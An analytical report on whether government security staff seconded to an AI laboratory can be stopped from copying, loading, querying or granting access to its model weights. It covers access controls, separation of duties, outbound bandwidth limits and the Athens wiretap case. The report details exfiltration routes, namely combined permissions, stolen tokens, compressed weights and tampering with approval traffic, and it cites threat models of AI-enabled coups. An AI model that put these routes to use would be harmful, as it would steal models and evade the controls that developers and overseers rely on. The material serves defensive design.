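# Whether government staff who help defend AI model weights can be prevented from running the models

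## What defending model weights and running a model involve

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are expensive to produce, but anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Foreign intelligence services want these weights, and some security experts doubt that a private company can protect them from a determined state unless its own government helps. But people who guard a computer system usually need deep access to it, and that access may be enough to run the model.

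Suppose an analyst from an intelligence agency works beside a laboratory's own security team, watching its servers for intruders to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. Monitoring software on each server shows the analyst which programs are running, which files they open and who has logged in. The agency would also find the model useful, but the laboratory has not agreed to let the agency use it. Preventing the analyst from using it would mean blocking them from reading the weights in usable form from a disk or a machine's memory, starting the model on any machine, or getting an answer from a copy that is already running. The analyst would also have to be blocked from changing the settings that decide who may do these things. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because monitoring software often runs with an administrator's rights.

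The laboratory in this example is invented. Its model has 1 trillion weights (also called parameters), which take up 1 terabyte, and runs in one data centre. Government staff fill six roles there: network analyst, server analyst, hardware inspector, key custodian, log auditor and incident responder.

### From stored numbers to an answer

The weights are stored as encrypted files most of the time. When the laboratory wants to run the model, a machine requests the decryption key from the key management system, the service that stores encryption keys and controls who or what may use them. If the rules allow it, the machine receives the key and loads the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic. The chips can only calculate with decrypted weights, so the weights must be decrypted at this point. In the strictest designs, they exist in decrypted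 form only inside the chip.

Inference software, the program that runs a trained model, then waits for requests. Each request includes some proof of who sent it. If the software accepts the proof, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the model to predict the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. Three words are about four tokens, so a 300-word answer takes roughly 400 passes through the model.

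Running the model therefore takes decrypted weights in accelerator memory, inference software, computing power, permission to start the program, and a request that the program accepts. The laboratory controls all five inside its data centre, but a thief who has the weights elsewhere can buy or write most of the rest. Four accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each can hold the invented laboratory's model, and a server with eight has more than half its memory free for answering requests.

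The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put the cost of inference, or running a model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost 78 million dollars, which would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens at that price. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights and can pay for inference needs only the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training, and may be able to work that out from the weights.

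Four abilities matter for the analyst and for everyone else who helps with the defence:

- Copying is making a duplicate of the weights that the laboratory does not control.
- Loading is starting the model on a machine, inside the laboratory or elsewhere.
- Querying is sending requests to a running copy and getting answers back.
- Granting is changing the rules so that someone, oneself included, may do one of the other three.

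Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines indefinitely, and the laboratory has no record of this use and no way to stop it. Someone who can load the model inside the laboratory may be able to run a copy without the filters and logs that the company applies to customers.

Querying looks like the mildest of the four, but for most purposes the answers are what a user wants. Large numbers of answers can also be used to train a cheaper imitation of the model, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), the United States' signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in warning that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Granting can take just one line in a settings file, so it is easy to overlook.

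Defending the weights does not in itself require any of the four. An analyst hunting for intruders does not need to ask the model a question. The tools create the difficulty, because the rights that let a person see everything on a server often also let that person change things on it.

### Why a laboratory might want government help

RAND interviewed 32 experts, six of them government specialists in information security. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the field of AI security, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) later estimated how long a laboratory would take to reach the top three levels.

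| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time to reach it, by the estimate of Gekker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | No estimate |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About one year, with private investment |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Two to three years, with private investment |
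| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least five years, with active support from national security agencies |

The argument for government help rests on the last row, SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from an industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker at that level as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the attack with a budget of up to 1 billion dollars. RAND thought in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Gekker and colleagues say this help consists of secure sites with classified protections and counterintelligence against state-sponsored infiltration, neither of which a company can supply for itself at scale.

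There is also an economic argument. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state plants a back door for use in wartime, this does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. A company also falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not.

The time estimates deserve some caution. Gekker and colleagues ranked their priorities in a workshop of 14 participants, but the specialists who wrote each part supplied its details, and the agenda does not show how they arrived at one, three or five years. Several of the authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to laboratories and governments and could gain from the recommendations. The task force behind the SL5 draft is more hopeful. It wants laboratories to be able to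 reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, well under five years from early 2026.

The task force's draft has five tiers of staff vetting. The task force regards these as the strongest approximation of government clearances that the private sector can manage, but lists as an open question whether private vetting is sufficient at all. Government investigators examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and in some cases a false statement to them carries legal consequences beyond losing the job. An employer's ordinary background check covers little more than criminal records and past employment. Thiergart and colleagues name classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority as ways a government could fill the gap, none of which requires a government employee to use the laboratory's computers.

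Agencies can provide a laboratory with secure sites, clearances, threat intelligence and money without any of their staff getting a login. Hands-on work such as monitoring, inspection, testing and emergency response does bring agency staff inside the laboratory, and it seems fair to ask whether the laboratory needs an agency to do each of these tasks.

Some experts would say that defending model weights mostly does not require government staff. Among those RAND interviewed about the upper security levels, some thought the SL3 measures are enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable class of attacker. If the first group is right, a laboratory can protect itself within about a year without government staff. If the second group is right, government staff may not add much. Even Gekker and colleagues estimate that private money can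 get a laboratory as far as SL4. Government custody can also fail, and RAND's examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security include several American intelligence agencies. But the interviewees disagreed most about the levels where government help would matter, so their views do not settle much either way.

A laboratory could also meet RAND's SL3 measures against insiders without having planned for an agency's analyst working inside it, who is an insider backed by a capable state. RAND places insiders at SL3, next to criminal gangs, and its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that tries to steal weights in secret. RAND adds that organisations will have a significantly harder time if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically.

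### Why use by the defenders worries some people and not others

The fullest statement of the worry is a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need many other people to cooperate. In one route they describe, senior officials in a government or an AI project gain sole use of superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, weapons development, strategy and persuasion, and use them to build up power until a coup becomes possible. An agency that guards the weights and can quietly run the model would be well placed to do this. The argument concerns future systems more than present ones, and it depends on one group having sole access, so one remedy in the paper is to share the strongest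 systems with several parties.

Others think a lawful government should have the best models and that delay is the greater danger. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, President Trump committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay", and *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) endorsed the idea. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants policy to also cover models that companies have finished training but not yet disclosed. It estimated that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of any public model.

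A person can hold both that the government should use frontier models and that it should do so under an agreement, with conditions that courts and legislators can examine. The real dispute is over the conditions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax its restrictions on certain military uses. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. An agency that could run the model through its work defending the weights would not need to win such a dispute, because no company restriction would apply to it.

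### What government bodies can already do

American agencies already query frontier models by agreement. Axios, in *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), reported that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability. CISA, whose job is to help protect civilian networks, did not have access, so a duty to defend evidently did not guarantee it.

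On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order instructing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars the government from turning it into a licensing system. The public may learn little about the results. Senator Budd's office, in its *CAISI Letter* (2026), cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings.

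The NSA's interest goes beyond testing. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on a panel that the agency wants "access to all the models", as Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. Defense One noted that access can mean using a company's service, having a version that runs inside a government environment, or getting access for security testing of classified networks. A company's service only lets users query the model. A version inside a government environment puts the weights on machines that the company may not run, and government staff may then be able to load or copy the model unless something in the installation prevents it.

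The NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to judge how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 for a time during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. A useful feature of access by agreement is that it can end, whereas a copy of the weights would have kept working throughout the dispute.

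In December 2026 the journalist Jim VandeHei reported that the NSA's part was larger than the public knew. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the agency scrutinises unreleased models closely and occasionally slows them, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei does not name the models or his sources for this, so it is hard to tell how far a scheme that is voluntary on paper has become compulsory in practice. He also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the top models. If he is right, the agency best able to help defend a laboratory has also said it wants the models for itself.

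Companies gave all of this access for testing or use, under terms they knew about. Access gained through defence work is different, even if the same agency has both kinds. A tester gets an account for a particular model and a set period, and the company can watch what the account does. A server analyst might be able to reach whatever the laboratory has in its data centre, including undisclosed models, at any time and without the usual safeguards. An agreement that lets the NSA query one model is therefore no reason to worry less about what its analysts could run.

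There appears to be no public evidence that government staff do defence work inside an AI laboratory today. VandeHei writes that the laboratories secure and police themselves. The government help on record comes from outside, such as the September warning about distillation and government specialists' work on the SL5 draft. Gekker and colleagues present secure government sites and government attack-testing of laboratories as projects that someone could launch or expand, and say only that some of their proposals have partial counterparts in current programmes. The Jerusalem Post, in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reported that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, which would extend government vetting without giving agency staff access to anyone's servers. The lack of public evidence is only weak reassurance, because a secondment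 of agency analysts could be kept secret. The administration and the laboratories talked about AI and encryption for months in 2026 before any of it became public.

Nevo comes closest to a concrete plan. He proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems with every technique a hostile state would use. In some of these exercises, the attackers would start with an insider's credentials.

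## Setting the requirement and dividing the defenders' work

"Government staff cannot run the model" is too vague to check, because it could mean that the staff have no account on the model, that they have signed a promise not to use it, or that the decryption key never reaches a machine they control. A testable statement has to name the person, the ability (copying, loading, querying or granting access), the circumstances, and whatever would stop the person. One example is "The server analyst, using every right that comes with the job, cannot copy the weights unless a laboratory employee also approves." A tester can check this by using the analyst's real account to try to copy the weights without that approval.

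The barriers come in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- Blocked means that cryptography or hardware stops the act. A hardware inspector who walks out with a disk of encrypted weights has a terabyte of useless data unless the key comes too.
- Needs a second party means that someone else has to act as well. For instance, the key management system releases the key to a new machine only after both the key custodian and a laboratory employee approve.
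- Detectable means that a person can do it alone but leaves a record they cannot erase. An analyst's administrator rights might let them open the weight files, while the server sends a note of each opening to a separate machine on which the analyst has no account.
- Forbidden means that only a rule stops it. The agency has promised that its analysts will not query the model, but an analyst's login would work if they tried.

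Detection is more useful against querying a model than against copying its weights. Copying 1 terabyte over a 10-gigabit network link takes a little over 13 minutes, and after that the agency has the weights whatever the log shows. If the log shows querying, the laboratory can close the account the next morning, and the agency keeps only the answers it already has.

Each ability gets the grade of the easiest route to it. Granting access is a route to the other three abilities, so their grades can be no stronger than its own. For example, if only a rule stops analysts from adding themselves to the list of approved users, then only a rule stops them from querying the model, however good the login system is.

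Tests for this already exist, at least for copying the weights. RAND's SL3 measures call for attack-testers to have access to the system's design and code and to try insider attacks, and its SL4 measures include automated and manual attempts to get the weights out. A laboratory could run the same exercises from the accounts it gives to government staff. A successful attempt would show that the barrier has failed, but unsuccessful ones would show only that these testers found no way through in the time they had. A claim of "blocked" therefore also needs someone to examine the design and explain why the act is impossible.

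### Why a contract earns only the lowest grade

A contract or policy works through the threat of a penalty and does not change what an analyst's account can do. The company has to find out about a breach, and a court or official has to be willing to act on it. Neither is certain when the other party is an intelligence agency, because the evidence may be secret and the agency's lawyers may think a clause permits more than the company's lawyers do.

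Companies may also struggle to find out whether government staff have kept a promise not to run the models. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts for AI often require zero data retention, meaning that the company keeps no record of what the government did with the model. A company that accepts the same term for defence work gives up its means of checking. Even for ordinary employees, RAND's SL3 measures include enforcing security policies through code instead of trusting staff to comply.

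A contract is still useful because it gives an analyst grounds to refuse an improper request and gives a court terms to enforce. It can also require both sides to install a real control, such as a second approver for every key release. Adding the approver moves the ability up a grade, and removing the approver moves it back down, even if the contract still requires one.

### The six roles

The table shows what each of the six government roles in the invented laboratory must see and do to be useful. The question marks stand for the 24 grades that a designer has to decide.

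| Role | Must see | Must be able to do | Copying | Loading | Querying | Granting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network analyst | Which machines exchange data, how much and when | Raise an alarm and ask for a connection to be cut | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Server analyst | Programs, opened files and logins on each server | Write detection rules and collect suspicious files | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Hardware inspector | The inside of machines, their parts and built-in software | Open, test and reject equipment | ? | ? | ? | ? |
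| Key custodian | Each request to use a decryption key | Approve or refuse the request | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Log auditor | Records of logins, key releases and settings changes | Search the records and report what looks wrong | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Incident responder | Everything relevant on a machine under attack | Isolate and rebuild machines, and disable accounts | ? | ? | ? | ? |

People in several roles could do their jobs with fewer rights than their tools usually give them. The server analyst could write detection rules for a laboratory employee to install, and the log auditor never needs to change anything.

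The other roles are harder to restrict. The custodian grants access by approving key requests, so that job cannot exclude granting altogether. An incident responder may need broad rights at very short notice, and the hardware inspector needs physical access to the machines that hold the decrypted weights while the model runs.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Security engineers have standard principles for dividing work like this. The usual reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the American government's standards institute. The task force behind the SL5 draft based its own standard on this catalogue.

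Least privilege, control AC-6 in the catalogue, means giving people and programs only the access their tasks require. Programs are included because software that runs with more rights than its user can pass those rights on. For example, an analyst with a limited account who can use monitoring software to run any command on every server has administrator rights in practice.

A laboratory could give a seconded intelligence analyst full administrator rights and still comply with the part of AC-6 that prohibits privileged access by people from outside the organisation. NIST's definition of an insider includes anyone the organisation treats as equivalent to an employee, such as contractors and people "detailed from other organizations". When applying this prohibition, the laboratory should treat the analyst as an outsider, even if they have a staff badge.

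Separation of duties, control AC-5, means dividing a sensitive operation so that no one person can complete it. NIST's example is that those who manage access rights should not also manage the audit records, since they could give themselves access and then delete the evidence. In the invented laboratory, the key custodian and the log auditor must therefore be different people, and the log auditor must have no power to change permissions.

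Dual authorisation, control AC-3(2), applies the same idea to a single action by requiring two authorised people to approve it. Thiergart and colleagues want this for operations on the weights, with at least one approver from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. They also want technology to enforce it, through either an approval system or a cryptographic secret split so that neither person holds all of it. With this enforcement, the grade is "needs a second party". If a single administrator could skip the second approval, the grade would drop to "detectable" or "forbidden".

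### How two harmless permissions combine

Suppose the key management system releases the decryption key to any machine labeled "inference server". The hardware inspector replaces faulty machines and labels the new ones for service. The inspector can't log in to any machine, so the right to label machines gives the inspector no other access. The server analyst has full administrator rights over a test machine for trying out detection tools. That machine holds no weights, so this seems harmless too.

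If the inspector labels the analyst's test machine as an inference server, the machine can fetch the encrypted weights and receive the key. The analyst, as its administrator, can then read and copy the decrypted weights. A designer who examined each role separately might have marked copying as "blocked" in both rows.

NIST warns that breaches of separation can span several systems, and tells organisations to consider all those systems together. This is a lot of work even with six roles, because people in those roles could cooperate in 57 different combinations. The same problem arises inside the chips. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually authorised operations to get data out, and they report that current AI accelerators have no mechanism to prevent them.

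The laboratory can close this gap by taking the right to label away from the inspector. NIST's catalogue describes mandatory access control, a strict form under which people with access to something cannot pass that access on, change security labels or alter the rules. Under the looser, discretionary form they can, so anyone with access can also grant it to others. But even the strict form lets an organisation exempt some trusted people. Somebody also has to label the replacement machines, and the laboratory still has to decide who does that and whether they can do it alone.

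### Six officials in one chain of command

NIST says the purpose of separating duties is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a short guide for state agencies, explains that a wrongdoer would have to collude with at least one other user. This is a real obstacle for a corrupt employee, who has to find a willing colleague and could be reported by anyone who refuses.

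Dividing a task between two people gives little protection when the same superior can order both to cooperate. In the example above, the inspector and the analyst could simply follow their agency's instructions without having to trust or persuade each other, and each might know only their own half of the task. NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation to make collusion less likely, but every pair on the rota would still answer to the same agency.

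Some invented figures show how much this matters. Say there is a 1 per cent chance that any one official would misuse the model on their own initiative, and a 2 per cent chance that someone above them orders all of them to cooperate. If misuse takes *n* officials, its probability is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01ⁿ

The probability of misuse is 3.0 per cent if it takes one official, 2.0 per cent if it takes two, and still 2.0 per cent if it takes six. Requiring a second official removes almost all the risk from rogue individuals, but adding officials does not reduce the risk from the institution itself. If misuse instead takes one official and one laboratory employee, whom no official can command, the probability falls to about 0.15 per cent, even if the employee is five times as likely as an official to go along with it.

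This model unfairly assumes that officials always obey. If each of the six had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing or reporting an improper order, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one did. Separation within the government therefore gives some protection even against an order from above. But a superior can replace someone who refuses, and officials have little reason to refuse an order that is lawful or looks lawful to them. Forethought also warns that as AI takes over officials' work, there may be nobody left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

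Drawing the six from different agencies would prevent any one agency head from commanding all of them, but the president still could. Staff from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, for example, answer to three different departments.

Protection against the institution requires a second party that the government cannot command or dismiss. A laboratory employee is the natural candidate, but if the chief executive can order the employee to approve, the agency needs to win over only the chief executive. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate, perhaps for payment and often in secret. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers' security hold up even against their own senior executives.

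The company might also lose its independence. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the American government may seek greater control over AI development as it recognises the national security stakes, and could achieve something like nationalisation without formally taking over any company. If that happened, requiring a company employee's approval would protect very little, which is a reason to give a share of control to someone outside both the government and the company.

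An outside approver would need to know what they were approving, which may be difficult to arrange. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview under the June executive order. It describes the question of who may use frontier models as moving from open politics into national security. An outsider without clearance might end up approving requests on trust.

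### A helper who is also an attacker

The agencies best able to defend a laboratory against foreign states also break into foreign systems. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the NSA has both an offensive and a defensive mission. By helping to defend a laboratory, its analysts would learn where the weights are and which events set off an alarm. RAND advises SL3 designers to assume that attackers have unexpected advantages, because they are insiders, know of unpublished software flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its developers. An agency that had helped with the defence for a few years might have all three advantages.

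There may be a precedent for an agency strengthening a system while keeping a way in. RAND recounts that by 1974 both IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers that became public only in the late 1980s. The NSA used this knowledge to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher, without telling the public. It also allegedly influenced the choice of key size so that it could break the cipher by trying every key. If that is true, a laboratory has reason to fear that an agency helping with its defences might do the same.

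The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products. The American government also has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own use, so an agency might know of a flaw in the laboratory's servers and not report it.

None of these cases involves an agency abusing a defensive post inside a company, and the claim about key size is still an allegation. But the cases are good evidence that an agency can pursue both aims at once, and a laboratory has no obvious way to tell from the quality of the help which aim takes priority.

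This leads to a simple argument that the project is hopeless. A laboratory asks for help because it cannot keep out the most capable states, but the helper belongs to one of those states. Any laboratory that needs the helper is therefore too weak to exclude it.

That argument is flawed because it describes the laboratory before it gets help. An agency could contribute advice, testing and vetting, and leave behind a defence that works against everyone, including the agency. Good cryptography has this property. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Open designs also let outsiders check what a helper contributed. The key size of the Data Encryption Standard was public, so critics could calculate how much computing an attack would take. RAND notes that Curve25519, a component of many modern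 encryption systems, became popular partly because people suspected that the NSA had chosen the values in the more standard alternatives.

A data centre is much harder than a cipher to secure against someone who knows the design, because its security depends on a great deal of software, hardware and human behaviour rather than on a key that may be only 32 bytes long. RAND's SL4 measures include restricting sensitive details of how the laboratory protects the weights, which suggests that some of the protection still comes from attackers not knowing those details. Gekker and colleagues' ten most important priorities include a tamper-proof hardware module for weights and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a given security property. Both would help, but they are still largely work for the future.

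The reply therefore holds for some barriers but not others. Knowing the design does not help the analyst use an ability that is "blocked" by sound cryptography and a small piece of hardware that outsiders have examined. It may help a lot if the ability is only "detectable", because an analyst who knows exactly what the servers record can look for an action they don't record.

The argument also sets the wrong standard. No arrangement for defence work can guarantee that the NSA could never break into a laboratory, because the NSA could try whether or not its staff worked there, but the arrangement can determine how much easier the defence work makes it to gain access. Breaking in from outside takes a deliberate operation against an American company, which someone has to authorise and may later have to justify. An analyst with the wrong permissions could get the same access alone in a few minutes.

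## Monitoring networks

The network analyst's role is probably the easiest of the six to separate from running the model, because the analyst can watch traffic without sending any. The analyst has to notice, for example, that a storage server has started sending a terabyte to an unfamiliar address, and then ask a laboratory employee to cut the connection. But some monitoring equipment lets the analyst do far more than this.

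### Four ways to watch traffic

A passive copy duplicates network traffic for the analyst while the original continues to its destination. An optical splitter makes the copy by sending part of the light in a fibre to a machine that only receives. A network switch can make the same copy in software, but the splitter is safer because the switch's administrator can turn the monitoring port into an ordinary two-way connection.

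A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Cisco's *Zero-Fail Connectivity for Air-Gapped Networks* describes it as a physical "one-way valve" for bringing outside data into an isolated network. For monitoring, the laboratory would point the link outwards, so data reaches the analyst and nothing can be sent back. Because the receiver cannot request lost data, the sender usually numbers the records and sends each one more than once.

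A flow record lists the two machines that communicated, the time, the duration and the number of bytes sent each way, but none of the content. It is similar to a line on an itemised phone bill.

Inline equipment sits in the path of the traffic. To inspect the content of encrypted traffic, it has to decrypt it and then encrypt it again before passing it on. This works only if the laboratory's machines accept the device as if it were the traffic's intended destination.

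An analyst who has only a splitter, a one-way link or a set of flow records cannot query the model, because a query has to reach the inference software and nothing travels from the analyst's machine to the laboratory's. If the analyst reads flow records by logging in to a server inside the laboratory, however, the login gives them some access to the laboratory's network, even though the records are harmless. Sending the records over a one-way link removes the need for a login.

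A passive copy of unencrypted traffic can still reveal too much. A splitter on the cable between storage and the accelerators would collect the whole model the next time a machine loaded it. It would also collect passwords and the model's answers to other people. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since a rival could use them for distillation. The laboratory therefore has to encrypt the traffic and keep the keys from the analyst. If it does, and the analyst has no other account, all four abilities are blocked.

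### What a decrypting device exposes

An analyst who administers an inline device that decrypts traffic can read the passwords and access tokens that pass through it. An access token is a string of characters that a program presents as proof of identity instead of a password. Until the token expires, anyone who holds it may be able to send requests as its owner, unless the laboratory has tied it to a particular machine.

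This makes an analyst's queries hard to trace, because the laboratory's log would record them under the name of the employee whose token the analyst used.

The device can also alter traffic. If a laboratory administrator sends an instruction to add one user to the approved list, the device could add a second name. Government staff would then be forbidden from granting access but not prevented from doing so, and the same would be true of the other three abilities. A laboratory could prevent such alterations by having administrators cryptographically sign each change, so that the receiving machine rejects altered ones, but it would have to do this for every kind of instruction that matters.

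Inline inspection is also less useful in an AI data centre than in an office. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), most traffic in data centres that train frontier models runs between machines inside the building, at volumes that may make ordinary companies' monitoring techniques infeasible. The natural place for inspection is therefore the boundary of the data centre, where a laboratory employee can run the decrypting device and pass on only its alerts.

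### The network in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no connection to any outside network. It contains smaller isolated zones called weight enclaves, which hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference. A weight enclave is a section of the network in one building, not a hardware-protected enclave of the kind used in confidential computing. Only approved and cryptographically signed code may run in a weight enclave. Research experiments that the model designs run elsewhere in the isolated network.

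Because the network is isolated, an analyst would have to work inside the laboratory's secure area or receive records on a disk. A live feed to the agency's headquarters would be an outside connection, even over a one-way link. In the secure area, two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest tier of vetting needs an escort. Working there is inconvenient for the agency, but it lets the laboratory see what the analyst is doing.

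The draft's most unusual measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The limit has to be in hardware so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. Anything too large for the link, such as a copy of the model for another site, must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say that laboratories should set the limit according to the model's size and the threat they face, and list the specific thresholds as an open question.

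At least one laboratory, Anthropic, already restricts outbound traffic. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that can block traffic when the volume looks suspicious. Anthropic gives no figure for the limits, but says it expects them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

### What a bandwidth limit stops

The invented laboratory's model is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and dividing this by the link's speed gives the time needed to copy it. The table also shows the time for a compressed copy, and how much text the link carries at four bytes a token.

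| Outbound limit | Copying 1 terabyte | Copying a compressed version (144 gigabytes) | Tokens of text per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | 2.7 trillion |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days | 2.7 billion |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 133 days | 270 million |

The compressed column matters because a thief needs only a copy that can be restored later, not one that runs efficiently. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After a little retraining, it lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. At the same rate, the invented laboratory's trillion parameters would fit in about 144 gigabytes.

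Larger models may compress even further. The researchers think 0.1 bits per parameter might be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. With that much compression, copying the invented laboratory's model at 100 kilobits per second would take 12 days. The researchers infer the 0.1 figure from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not show that a model compressed so far still works well. A careful designer would still treat 2.5 years as an upper bound on the copying time.

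A limit of 100 kilobits per second does very little to prevent querying. It lets through 270 million tokens a day, enough for about 675,000 answers of 300 words. An official who asked the model 100 questions a day would use about 40,000 tokens, less than one part in 6,000 of that allowance. To stop that official by bandwidth alone, the laboratory would have to cut the limit for everyone to about 15 bits per second, which would also prevent its own staff from using the model. The limit in the draft is not meant to stop querying, since requests and answers are expected to cross the boundary of a weight enclave.

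The limit also works only if the laboratory's legitimate output is small compared with the model. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt predicts that the lifetime output of a laboratory's most powerful model will probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model. If it were a thousand times larger and the lifetime were one year, a link just fast enough for the output could carry the weights out in under nine hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

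Greenblatt mainly suggests keeping a weaker model, whose theft the laboratory could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so the link only has to carry the corrections. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this kind of compression on chatbot conversations and needed fewer than 2 bits per token, against the 32 bits assumed in the table. The laboratory could then send the same 270 million tokens a day over a link of about 5 kilobits per second. At that speed, copying the full terabyte would take about 50 years, and copying the 144-gigabyte version would take about seven.

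In a more extreme experiment in the same paper, a small model asked a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem and then revised its answer. On easier tests it corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that only stronger models had solved, and on harder tests 7 to 38 per cent. A good deal of the gain came from the small model checking its own work, so these figures overstate how much of a strong model's ability ten bits can carry. On a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23 per cent with the stronger model's answers and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. Either way, tightening the limit hinders a thief far more than it hinders someone who wants answers.

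The limit has to apply to all the outbound links combined, since ten links at 100 kilobits per second can carry as much as one at 1 megabit per second. No government analyst should be able to change the limit, because raising it would be a form of granting.

### Two cases in which others used the monitoring function

Phone companies have long had to build monitoring into their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. In two well-documented cases, someone else used these systems or the information in them.

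The earlier case took place at Vodafone Greece, where between August 2004 and March 2005 intruders tapped the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, and an employee of the American embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the method from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. Vodafone's switches came from Ericsson, whose wiretapping system had two parts. One, inside the switch, copied the calls. The other was a management program in which staff entered each court order. It kept a list that an auditor could compare with the active wiretaps.

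Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, but a software upgrade in early 2003 put the copying part into its switches without the management program. The intruders installed software that operated the copying part directly and sent each copied call to one of their own mobile phones. They kept their list of targets in a hidden area of memory and altered the commands that would have shown the extra software running. Nobody noticed until a fault stopped some text messages from arriving and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate.

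The method is well established, but investigators found no recordings, and Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say whether the intruders broke in from outside or had help from an employee. Vodafone made the investigation harder by removing the software the day after isolating it, which probably warned the intruders, and by later wiping access logs during an upgrade. Greek investigators eventually linked the phones to the American embassy, and in 2015 the authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American intelligence officer, though a warrant does not prove who was responsible.

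Vodafone had a wiretapping function that nobody there was using, but it lacked the management program, whose list would have exposed the function's misuse. A laboratory would be in a similar position if it bought a monitoring device for flow records and the device also had a decryption feature that was switched off. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis's note on the case, includes the reactions of two security researchers. Matt Blaze thought the case showed that built-in wiretapping interfaces become inviting targets for abuse, and Steven Bellovin agreed and stressed the importance of logging.

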